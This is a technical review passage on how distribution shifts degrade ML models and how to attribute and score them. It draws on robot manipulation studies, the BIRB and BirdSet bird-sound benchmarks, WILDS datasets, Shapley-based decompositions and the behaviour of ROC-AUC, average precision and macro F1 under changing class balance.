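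Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, had a real robot pick up objects from a tabletop. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in familiar conditions, 88.9% with a new background, 80.6% with new distracting objects and 52.8% with a new tabletop texture. The table compares their results for two pairs of changes with each rule's predictions.

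| New table texture plus | Only the worse change matters | Harms multiply | Harms add | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| New distracting objects | 52.8% | 46.4% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that adding a second change to the new texture made the task no harder. The results fit that reading best but are too imprecise to rule out the others. The percentages correspond to 19 successes in 36 attempts with the new texture alone, 20 with a new background added and 18 with distracting objects added. A success rate near 50% over 36 attempts has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

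In simulation, Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven factors, including lighting and camera position. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6% (relative) of the rate for the harder factor alone. Two of the other five pairs were easier than the harder factor alone. Xie and colleagues infer that researchers can study the factors one at a time. But if the easier factor reduces success by only a few percent, a pair can fall within the 6% band even if the two factors' effects multiply.

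Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, reached the opposite conclusion. They worked with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and a control model called OpenVLA-OFT. They combined pairs of six changes, including camera position, lighting, image noise and the robot's starting position, and repeated the tests 2,000 times. Their measure is a covariance among successful attempts, which simplifies to

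Δ = (s₁₂ s₀ − s₁ s₂) / (s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²

It is negative exactly when s₁₂ is below s₁ s₂ / s₀, the value expected if the harms multiply. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so two changes together did more damage than this rule predicts from their separate effects.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the harms added up in percentage points. In the main experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of unchanged tasks, 59.7% with a new camera position and 37.2% with a new starting position for the robot. For both changes together, the multiplication rule predicts 22.9%, while simple addition predicts −0.2%. Harms this severe can't simply add, because success can't fall below zero.

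Training data is a likelier explanation for the disagreement between the two studies than the choice of prediction. The choice of prediction alone doesn't explain it, because a result below the multiplication rule's prediction is also below the result for the worse change alone, as long as both changes do some harm. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated robot in 5 to 100 environments that varied in all the factors under test. Fei and colleagues tested a model trained on standard LIBERO tasks, where conditions such as the camera position vary much less. Training on varied scenes may teach a model to ignore several changes at once.

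The size of the changes probably matters too. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that robots generally performed worse on pairs of changes the further each change departed from the original scene. Harms could therefore appear to combine in a benchmark with severe changes but hardly at all in one with mild changes.

Newer control models perform much better under some single changes. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 88.4% success with new camera positions and 88.3% with image noise on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, compared with 56.4% and 75.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. But each of the benchmark's 10,030 tasks involves only one of its seven kinds of change, so these results don't show whether newer models also perform better under pairs of changes.

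## How can the effect of each shift be separated?

The main objection to combined-shift benchmarks is that researchers can't tell from a low score what went wrong. If a model does badly on BIRB's soundscapes, it may have memorized its training recordings, it may confuse a bird with other species that live nearby, or wind may drown out the calls. Each problem needs a different fix. Researchers can partly answer the objection by adding intermediate test sets, training comparison models or reweighting the data they already have.

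### BIRB's four evaluation sets

To separate the effects of these shifts, Hamer and colleagues trained their bird-sound networks on part of Xeno-Canto and tracked ROC-AUC on four sets of recordings during training. Every species in the Pennsylvania recordings also occurs in Xeno-Canto, so the experiment does not test how the networks handle new species.

| Evaluation set | What differs from the row above | What a lower score suggests |
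|---|---|---|
| A sample of the training recordings | – | – |
| Held-out Xeno-Canto recordings, same species mix | The model has not trained on these recordings | Overfitting |
| Held-out Xeno-Canto recordings, Pennsylvania's species mix | Species proportions | Label shift |
| Pennsylvania soundscapes | Recorder and surroundings | Covariate shift |

Averaged over species, the move to soundscapes lowered the score more than the new species mix did. The models also did noticeably worse on held-out recordings than on the training sample, which suggests some overfitting. That drop varied widely between species, perhaps because the rare ones have so few training recordings.

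Individual species often differed from the average. For the American goldfinch, the species mix hardly mattered and the soundscapes caused most of the drop. Both changes lowered scores for the black-and-white warbler, but neither did for the chestnut-sided warbler. Hamer and colleagues attribute the scarlet tanager's lower scores to label shift in their main text, but to both shifts in the appendix.

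Label shift can lower ROC-AUC here because the negative examples for each species come from all the other species, whose proportions change. Suppose birds that sound like tanagers make up 1% of the worldwide recordings and 10% of the Pennsylvania mix. Tanagers are then harder to pick out in Pennsylvania, even though their song is the same.

Xeno-Canto has more than 10,000 species and the Pennsylvania recordings have 48, so their average scores are comparable only if both averages cover the same 48 species. Scores for single species don't have this problem.

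The drop in performance from the resampled Xeno-Canto recordings to the soundscapes still has several possible causes. The microphone, the place, the distance to the birds, the number of birds calling at once and the quality of the labels all change. The match in species mix is also approximate, since a soundscape window can contain several birds or none. To isolate the microphone's effect, researchers would have to record the same birds at the same moment with both microphones.

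Hamer and colleagues also used the Pennsylvania region to choose settings for their main models. If they kept those settings here, the models were already partly tuned to these soundscapes, and the drop could be larger in another region.

### The order of the changes matters

BIRB's experiment changes the species mix first and the recorder second. The opposite order could give a different answer, as these invented scores show:

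| | Original recorder | New recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Original species mix | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| New species mix | 0.86 | 0.65 |

If the species mix changes first, label shift lowers the score by 0.04 and the new recorder lowers it by another 0.21. If the recorder changes first, it lowers the score by 0.15 and label shift lowers it by another 0.10. The total drop is 0.25 in either order. The drops from each change alone, 0.04 and 0.15, add up to only 0.19, so combining the changes lowers the score by an extra 0.06. Measuring the changes in sequence attributes all of this extra drop to whichever comes second.

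In BIRB's experiment, any such extra drop in performance is attributed to covariate shift. To measure the shifts in the other order, Hamer and colleagues would need soundscapes with Xeno-Canto's species mix, which they can't build because their soundscape recordings cover only 48 species. They could approximate that mix by resampling the soundscapes so that those 48 species appear in the same relative proportions as in Xeno-Canto.

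Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over all possible orders instead. The result is a Shapley value, which comes from a method in game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the change in performance when only the changes in the set S take place. The share of one change, d, is then

share(d) = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S) ]

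where S contains the changes that come before d in a given order. In the example, label shift gets a share of (0.04 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.07, and the recorder gets (0.15 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.18. The shares always add up to the total drop, and a change that never affects performance gets a share of zero.

This is a reasonable way to divide the drop in score among the shifts, but it doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. Removing the label shift while keeping the new recorder would raise the score from 0.65 to 0.75, a gain of 0.10 rather than 0.07. Removing only the effect of the recorder would raise it by 0.21. A developer choosing what to fix should compare these gains.

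The method also needs a score for every combination of changes. Two changes require four scores, but separating four (the microphone, the place, the species mix and the overlap of calls) would require 16. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 paper on models that outline structures in medical images, also lacks some combinations and estimates their scores by reweighting the training data.

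### When the test set is harder for any model

Test examples may be hard even for a model trained on similar ones, as with the held-out traffic scenes in *ControlledShifts*. Koh and colleagues give the example of GlobalWheat, a WILDS dataset for finding the heads of wheat plants in photographs. They trained a model on fields in Europe and tested it on fields in North America and Australia. Accuracy was 77.1% on new photographs from the European fields and 51.2% on the others. The shift may not account for the whole gap of about 26 percentage points, because farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart.

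To control for difficulty, Koh and colleagues moved half the test photographs into the training set in place of an equal number of European ones. On the remaining half, the model trained on this mixed set scored 63.3% and the model trained only on European photographs scored 49.6%. The difference of 13.7 points is about half the drop in score that the shift had appeared to cause.

Results for single photo sessions show difficulty and shift separately:

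| Session | Trained partly on the test regions | Trained only on Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Manhattan, Kansas (2016) | 73.5% | 53.2% |
| Maricopa, Arizona (April 2020) | 48.9% | 17.9% |

The Canadian photographs were easy for both models, while those from Kansas were easy only for the model trained on photographs from there. The Arizona photographs were hard for both models. Koh and colleagues attribute this to strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves, but the shift made the photographs much harder.

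The comparison model's score is probably lower than what is achievable on the test regions. Only about a quarter of its training photographs came from those regions, and a model trained entirely on photographs from them might do better. The drop caused by the shift could then be more than 13.7 points. Koh and colleagues did not train such a model for any WILDS dataset, because it would need as many labelled examples from the test domains as the original model had from the training domains.

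They did train mixed comparison models for other datasets where they had enough data. For FMoW, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with the comparison model and 32.3% with the standard one. They considered this check unnecessary for iWildCam because they had assigned cameras to training and test at random, so the two groups should be about equally difficult.

The check was not feasible for CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, because some demographic groups are mentioned in too few comments to train a separate model. A standard model was 92.2% accurate overall but only 56.0% accurate on the demographic group where it did worst. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from noisier labels, because annotators may disagree more about comments on some groups.

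BIRB's four evaluation sets don't include this kind of control, since all the models were trained on Xeno-Canto. A good comparison model for Pennsylvania would be difficult to train with only six hours of audio from there. Even a model trained on Pennsylvania soundscapes may struggle to identify a faint call under heavy wind. The drop that Hamer and colleagues attribute to covariate shift may therefore include some difficulty that even a fully robust model would face.

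### Comparing errors on shared inputs

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate the causes of a drop in performance by comparing the model's errors on inputs that are common in both the original place and the new one. They need labelled examples from both places, though far fewer from the new place than training a model would take. They don't need to build new test sets or retrain the model.

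As before, p is the distribution of the training data and q that of the data in use. Let e_p(x) be the model's average error on input x in the training setting, and e_q(x) its average error on the same input in use. The shared distribution s gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The total rise in error then splits into three parts, where E_s[e_p] means the average of e_p over inputs drawn from s:

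- **Harder familiar inputs:** E_s[e_p] − E_p[e_p]
- **A changed link between inputs and classes:** E_s[e_q] − E_s[e_p]
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** E_q[e_q] − E_s[e_q]

The parts add up to E_q[e_q] − E_p[e_p] because the intermediate terms cancel. Here is an invented example with three kinds of audio clip:

| Kind of clip | Share in training | Share in use | Share in s | Error in training setting | Error in use |
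|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| Windy | 25% | 25% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Insect chorus | 0% | 50% | 0% | Undefined | 40% |

Error rises from 9% in the training setting to 30% in use. On the shared clips, it would be 12% with the old link between sounds and species and 18% with the new one. Harder familiar clips therefore account for 3 points of the rise, the changed link for 6 and unfamiliar clips for 12.

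Real inputs don't come sorted into three kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from each place. With equal amounts of data from both places, they weight each training example in proportion to its probability of coming from the new place, and each example from the new place in proportion to its probability of coming from the training data. In the example, a windy training clip counts twice as much as a quiet one, because windy clips are equally common in both places.

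Each of the three parts suggests a different repair. Cai and colleagues tested this on census data by creating drops in accuracy with known causes. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using people's level of education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed link between the inputs and employment, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

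They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young people, inputs that were familiar but harder accounted for more of the drop. Giving older people more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

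The distinction between harder familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones is less meaningful than these examples suggest. Cai and colleagues concede that dividing the performance drop between the two can be somewhat arbitrary. They recommend treating them as similar kinds of change when diagnosing a real failure.

The division also depends on how one describes the inputs. For FMoW's satellite images, Cai and colleagues used the features that a network had learned. With standard training, changes in how common those features were accounted for most of the drop in performance. DANN, a domain alignment method, reduced this part of the drop but increased the part caused by a changed link between features and classes, and it did no better overall. Both analyses used the same images, so the measured "covariate shift" depends partly on the network as well as the data.

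The analysis can also use the class y in place of x, which separates the effect of new class proportions from the effect of changes within each class. This version suits bird data because the species produces the sound, but the changes within each class would again include the microphone, the place and everything else that affects a recording.

### The same drop can have two explanations

The choice between these versions matters because data alone may not show which one applies. Zhang and colleagues give an example with numbers instead of classes. In the label shift case, y causes x and the average of y changes. In the covariate shift case, x causes y and the average of x changes. The squared error of a model that multiplies x by a constant rises by the same amount in both cases.

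Zhang and colleagues therefore require the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. They treat the distribution of each variable given its direct causes as a separate part that can change. They estimate the model's performance under every combination of changes by reweighting the training data, then use these estimates to compute the Shapley values.

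They applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. They reduced the number of older patients in the training data to create a known cause of error. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to the change in age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6%. The two figures need not match, because a Shapley share doesn't measure how much a fix would reduce the error, and the extra patients may have helped in other ways.

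For Camelyon17, the assumed graph runs from image to label, because pathologists decide whether there is a tumour by looking at the image. The method then attributed most of the drop in performance between hospitals to changes in the images, and less to a changed link between images and labels. This seems plausible given the differences in staining, but the result depends on the assumed graph and on the image features, which came from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

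*ShapShift* (2026) describes a trade-off in earlier methods, which either rely on assumptions about causes, the structure of the shift or the subject matter, or divide the performance drop only into broad categories. Cai and colleagues' method doesn't need a detailed causal graph, but it can't identify which of many variables changed.

### New classes have nothing to reweight

Reweighting changes how much existing examples count, so it can't supply examples that the training data lacks. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that anything that can occur in use can also occur in training. The weight for a Hawaiian honeycreeper with no training recordings is undefined, as it is in the correction for new class proportions.

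Cai and colleagues need only some overlap, because they count everything outside it as unfamiliar. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which uses their method to compare consumers simulated by language models with real ones, makes the stricter assumption that every type of real consumer also occurs in the simulated group.

Even with the looser condition, the result for a new species would be uninformative, because the method would have no score for that species in the training setting to compare with. It would count the entire error as unfamiliar, whether the model failed because it had never learned the species or because the recorder made the song faint.

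Overlap can also fail for familiar species. If background noise reveals whether a clip is a focal recording or part of a soundscape, the second classifier will give nearly every clip a probability close to 0 or 1. The few clips with intermediate probabilities would then get most of the weight, and they may not represent either collection well.

BIRB can separate the effect of novelty from that of the recorder more directly. Hamer and colleagues trained one EfficientNet with the Hawaiian species and one without, and tested both on focal recordings and soundscapes, which gives the four combinations needed for a Shapley calculation. The small difference between the two networks suggests that novelty accounts for little of the drop with BIRB's standard search. This approach requires training a second network, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible without its training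 data.

Some tests for a changed relationship between inputs and outputs train a model on one dataset and measure its errors on another. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that such a test can give a false positive when only the inputs have changed, because the model makes errors on inputs unlike its training data.

It proposes a measure based on how much an example reveals about which dataset it came from. If D is the dataset, this information splits exactly into two parts:

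I(D; X, Y) = I(D; X) + I(D; Y | X)

I(D; X) measures the change in the inputs, and I(D; Y | X) measures the change in the link between inputs and labels. In experiments with ten competing measures, only this approach and another estimate of I(D; Y | X) separated the two kinds of change cleanly. But the measure describes how different the datasets are, and a large difference may have little effect on a particular model's accuracy. The same total also equals I(D; Y) + I(D; X | Y), where the first term measures label shift and the second measures changes within each class. Because both splits are exact, researchers still have to choose between them.

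### Which kind of change is most common?

Liu and colleagues studied this question on a larger scale with WhyShift, a collection of test cases with natural shifts in five tabular datasets. They ran more than 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common, although existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues later expanded the work to eight datasets and 90,000 configurations in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023) and reached the same conclusion.

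The result for Camelyon17 is the opposite, which fits what Liu and colleagues expect, that changes in p(y|x) matter less in images than in tables. WhyShift is therefore weak evidence about bird recordings, especially since BIRB's experiment doesn't measure these changes separately.

### Looking inside the average

A small average drop can hide a large drop for some groups, as it did for some of BIRB's species. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. Despite this small difference, the model could be failing a particular group of patients.

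With the SHIFT method, the user first sets a minimum group size and the largest acceptable rise in error. SHIFT then tests whether changes in the inputs, or in the link between inputs and outcomes, have raised error beyond that limit in any group of at least that size. If so, it looks for a few variables that could explain the rise.

SHIFT requires no detailed causal graph and works with smaller datasets than some earlier methods. But it lists a variable as a possible explanation whenever the data fail to rule it out, so a small dataset may leave a long list for an expert to check. Singh and colleagues also change the inputs first and the link second, so their results depend on the order, as BIRB's do.

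Other recent work tries to identify the cause while a model is in use. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) sorts shifts into changes in how common a disease is, changes in the images, or both. Its method was accurate for five types of real shift in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Knowing the type helps because corrections for a new scanner can fail when the disease has become more common. However, the method doesn't measure how much each change has lowered accuracy.

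Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to measure that effect when labels from the new setting are late or missing. They reproduce the observed changes in older data with known labels, much as a benchmark designer would, and test the model on the altered data. Their method separates real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. This distinction generally improved their estimates of the model's current performance and of how much repairing the faults would improve it. They used real datasets but simulated the faults, so the method's accuracy on naturally occurring faults is less certain.

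## How should results be scored when class balance changes?

A classifier can score worse in a new forest even if it recognizes every sound as well as before, simply because the bird is rarer there. Suppose it raises an alarm for 80% of the clips that contain a certain bird and for 5% of those that don't. The first figure is the true positive rate (TPR), or recall, and the second is the false positive rate (FPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. With 10,000 clips:

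| Clips with the bird | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write precision as a function of the prevalence π, the share of examples that are positive:

precision = TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

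A researcher can therefore measure the two rates on one test set and calculate the expected precision at any other prevalence. This works only under strict label shift. If a windier site also raised the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, precision at 1% prevalence would be about 7%.

Accuracy can move in the opposite direction. In the table it rises from 93.5% to 94.9% as the bird gets rarer, and a classifier that never raised an alarm would score 99% in the second row. The simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) show the same pattern, with accuracy lowest when the two classes are about equally common.

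### Two ways to score a ranking

Precision also depends on the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. ROC-AUC and average precision avoid that choice by scoring the whole ranking. As a formula, ROC-AUC (the share of positive-negative pairs in the right order) is

ROC-AUC = Σ Σ [f(x⁺) > f(x⁻)] / (P N)

The sums run over all P positives x⁺ and N negatives x⁻, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. (The formula printed in the BIRB paper has the inequality reversed, which would give one minus the ROC-AUC.)

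To compute average precision (AP), go down the ranked list, note the precision at each positive, and take the mean. If rᵢ is the rank of the i-th positive, then

AP = (1/P) Σᵢ i / rᵢ

Average precision (AP) is a standard way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve. In the honeycreeper example, the two windows with the bird ranked first and third out of four, so the AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 and the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

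The two measures have different baselines. If a random ranking contains one positive and n negatives, the positive is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, and its AP is one divided by that rank. The expected AP is therefore

H(n + 1) / (n + 1), where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

This is about 0.29 with 9 negatives and 0.05 with 99. The expected ROC-AUC is 0.5 in both cases.

When a test set has many positives, a random ranking has an average precision (AP) close to the prevalence. Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Bioacoustic Foundation Models Hear Through the Noise?*, tested four models on whale calls, using test sets with 2,187 positive segments and 36,187 negative ones. A random ranking would have an AP of about 0.06. Their best model scored from 0.09 to 0.42, depending on how faint the calls were in the training and test data. The lowest score is close to chance.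 The highest is about seven times the baseline, though the same score would be poor on a balanced test.

### Why BIRB uses ROC-AUC

Hamer and colleagues wanted to compare scores between species, which the fixed baseline of 0.5 makes easier. They also cite an objection to measures like AP. For a species with only one call, moving that call from first to second place lowers AP by 0.5, and moving it from second to 1,000th lowers AP by only another 0.499. Yet an ecologist would hardly notice the first change and would probably never find the call after the second.

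To combine species, Hamer and colleagues use the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. It rewards an improvement more when the starting score is low:

| Scores of two species | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

This way of scoring suits a benchmark meant to discourage models that fail completely on some species, but it gives little credit for improvements on species that already score well. Raising a species' score from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of wrong windows that rank above a typical correct one, but raises that species' contribution by only about 1%.

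### What a good ROC-AUC can hide

If the classifier in the first table gives only yes-or-no answers and ties count as half, its ROC-AUC is 0.875 at both prevalences, but at 1% prevalence 86% of its alarms are false. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that the false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of negatives, so the rate can be low even when there are many false alarms.

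ROC-AUC also depends on parts of the ranking that nobody will use. An ecologist who checks only the top 500 of 73,000 windows doesn't care whether a missed call ranks 20,000th or 40,000th, but the difference affects ROC-AUC.

A third problem is that ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged, although a hospital that treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20% would treat fewer people. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that ROC-AUC describes an ideally calibrated version of the model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies. Label shift worsens calibration even when it doesn't change the ranking.

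Flores and colleagues propose a score for which the user specifies a range of plausible prevalences. The score adjusts the model's probabilities to each prevalence with the prior correction, then averages a cost-weighted loss over the range. It therefore penalizes bad probabilities where they could affect decisions. Like the prior correction, the method assumes strict label shift.

### Label shift can move ROC-AUC too

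Brabec and colleagues call ROC-AUC invariant to class imbalance, which is true if the positives and the negatives each keep the same distribution. As with the tanagers in Pennsylvania, label shift can change the mixture of species among the negatives. If each clip contains one species, a weighted average shows how much this matters for species c:

ROC-AUC(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ A(c, j)

Here wⱼ is the share of negatives from species j, and A(c, j) is the ROC-AUC for separating c from j alone. Suppose a model scores 0.60 at separating tanagers from similar-sounding birds and 0.98 at separating them from everything else. Its overall score is 0.976 if the similar birds make up 1% of the negatives, 0.942 if they make up 10%, and 0.79 if they make up half.

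Empty windows can have a similar effect because they are usually easy negatives. A quiet site can produce a higher ROC-AUC than a busy one even if the model separates the birds equally well at both. A random ranking has the same expected score in every BIRB region, but the negatives may be harder in some regions than in others. Researchers could report A(c, j) for the most easily confused pairs, or reweight the negatives so that every site has the same mixture.

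### Is average precision better for rare classes?

Many researchers think ROC-AUC can mislead when classes are imbalanced. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, repeats the common argument that abundant negatives dominate ROC-AUC, so even a large improvement on the rare class may barely change it. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring medical image analysis, describes ROC-AUC as easy to interpret but warns that it neglects precision when classes are imbalanced.

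McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not argue for it.

They show mathematically how the two measures differ. If t is the score of a randomly chosen positive and E is the average over positives, then

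ROC-AUC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) E[ FPR(t) / P(score > t) ]

The denominator P(score > t) is the share of all examples that score above t. It is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for more. Suppose 100 clips include two positives, ranked 2nd and 51st. Moving either one up a place raises ROC-AUC by 0.005. The same move raises AP by 0.25 for the clip ranked 2nd and by 0.0004 for the clip ranked 51st.

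McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is, not on class imbalance. They recommend ROC-AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for screening where missed cases are serious. They recommend the precision-recall measure for searches where false alarms are serious and fairness between groups is not a concern.

Their fairness concern is that the precision-recall measure can favour groups with more positives. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Repeatedly choosing changes that improved the precision-recall measure helped the first group much more, and in a more realistic version, the ranking within the second group got worse. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence between groups, but results were mixed where prevalence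 was similar. A bird benchmark that ranked clips from several sites together could have the same problem, because AP would tend to reward improvements at the sites where the species is common.

Their advice supports using average precision (AP) for an ecologist who checks only the top of BIRB's list. But Brabec and colleagues show that a change in prevalence can change which of two models scores higher on AP or F1 (a combination of precision and recall). The model with the higher score in one forest may therefore have the lower score where the bird is rarer, even if nothing else changes.

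AP may also be the wrong measure for someone who must keep the share of alarms that are false below a fixed limit. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures for this purpose and instead averages the highest recall a model can reach under different limits.

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision (AP) to choose models and also reports ROC-AUC. Combined-shift benchmarks could sensibly do the same and state each class's prevalence. If AP falls but ROC-AUC doesn't, the drop may only mean that the class is rarer. Rarity alone is a less likely explanation if both fall.

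### Averaging over classes and choosing the worst group

A macro average gives every class equal weight, but that doesn't make it independent of class proportions. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives an example that works equally well with animals. A model labels 15 of 25 fox photos correctly and calls the other ten badgers. It labels 10 of 15 badger photos correctly and calls the other five foxes. Now suppose there are ten times as many badgers and the model makes the same proportion of errors on each animal:

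| Measure | 15 badgers | 150 badgers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Badger F1 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Macro precision | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Macro recall | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The model is no worse at recognizing foxes, but it now labels more badger photos as foxes, which lowers its precision for foxes. Macro recall stays the same because each class's recall is calculated only from photos that truly belong to that class. Part of a change in macro F1 on iWildCam could therefore come solely from a change in the mix of animals. Opitz suggests removing this effect by reweighting the results as if all classes were equally common.

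Papers also use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then computes F1 from the two averages. Opitz notes that the results can differ by as much as 0.5, so scores from different papers can be compared safely only if both papers state the formula.

Worst-group accuracy, which FMoW uses for its five regions, doesn't change just because a region supplies more images. It can still change with the mix of classes inside a region, since some classes are easier than others. It also tends to be too low when groups are small. If a model were 60% accurate in each of five regions, with 100 test images per region, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 54% by chance alone. The Amazon review task uses a less extreme measure, the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th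 percentile.

### BirdSet's three measures

Rauch and colleagues report three measures for BirdSet, none of which requires a threshold for each species:

- **Class mean average precision (cmAP):** the AP for each species, averaged over species. It is sensitive to the top of each ranking but noisy for species with few labels.
- **ROC-AUC:** also averaged over species, with the same random baseline everywhere.
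- **Top-1 accuracy:** how often the species with the highest score in a segment is one of those present.

The first two metrics compare different segments for the same species, while top-1 accuracy compares different species within the same segment. If a model always scores one species too high, its top-1 accuracy can fall while the other two metrics stay the same. This may help explain why Perch had a higher top-1 accuracy than ConvNeXt (0.61 versus 0.51), although ConvNeXt had a slightly higher ROC-AUC.

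ConvNeXt's results also show how much prevalence can affect cmAP. Its ROC-AUC was almost the same for New York State (0.93) as for France and Spain (0.92), but its cmAP was 0.35 in New York and 0.62 in Europe. The New York set has about one annotation for every four segments, while the European set has several per segment. A typical species is therefore much rarer in the New York set, which probably explains much of the gap in cmAP.

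Rauch and colleagues describe the imbalance in each test set with Pielou's evenness index:

J = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of annotations that belong to species i, and S is the number of species. J is 1 if all species are equally common and approaches 0 as one species accounts for nearly all annotations. A collection with 50% sparrows, 30% warblers and 20% owls has a J of 0.94, while one with 12% sparrows, 81% warblers and 7% owls has a J of 0.56. Across BirdSet's test sets, J ranges from 0.54 in the High Sierra Nevada to 0.92 in France and Spain.

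Readers can use J to see when a few species may dominate top-1 accuracy. But J leaves out segments without birds, so readers still need prevalence figures to interpret AP.

### Few positives and repeated draws

Ten positive clips of a species give only a rough estimate of recall. If true recall is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for a species with 1,000 positive clips. A macro average weights all species equally, so the rarest species can contribute most of the average's uncertainty.

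The number of negative test clips also matters when false alarms are rare. Brabec and colleagues give an example with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. With 1,000 negative test clips, that rate means one false alarm, and a second would lower the estimated precision at 0.1% prevalence from 38% to 23%. They therefore advise against discarding test examples to match the prevalence in use. It is better to keep all the data, estimate recall and the false positive rate as precisely as possible, and calculate precision from the formula.

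Repeating an experiment doesn't remove this uncertainty. Hamer and colleagues average each BIRB score over five random sets of exemplars but give no intervals in their main results tables. Intervals based on the spread between these draws would mostly reflect the choice of exemplars. For the rare New York species, the draws also overlap because all exemplars come from the same few training windows. Two draws of 16 from 50 windows share about five on average.

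Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, found that the usual confidence intervals in few-shot learning reflect the random choice of test tasks but not the limited data behind them. This happens because researchers generate many small test tasks from one dataset and let the same examples appear in several of them. When Lafargue and colleagues stopped examples from appearing in more than one task, the intervals were notably wider.

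BirdSet reports the spread between training runs with different random seeds, which can be large. For example, EfficientNet's cmAP in the High Sierra Nevada was 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15. That region alone accounts for about 40% of the gap between EfficientNet and ConvNeXt in average cmAP. The spread between runs doesn't measure how much scores vary between sites, because even a model that gave identical results in every run could do much better or worse in another forest.

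### Why the number of sites matters more than the number of clips

Neighbouring windows in BIRB share half their audio, so a bird that sings for a minute can produce more than 20 positive windows with the same distance, microphone and background. Rauch and colleagues acknowledge that segments from one fixed recorder are related, but BirdSet treats each as an independent test example.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 clips from each of ten sites, and a model's accuracy averages 80% but varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 points. Treating all 10,000 clips as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points. But if the average is used to estimate accuracy at new kinds of sites from the same population, the sample size is ten, and the standard error is about 3.2 points. Adding clips from the same ten sites would barely reduce that error.

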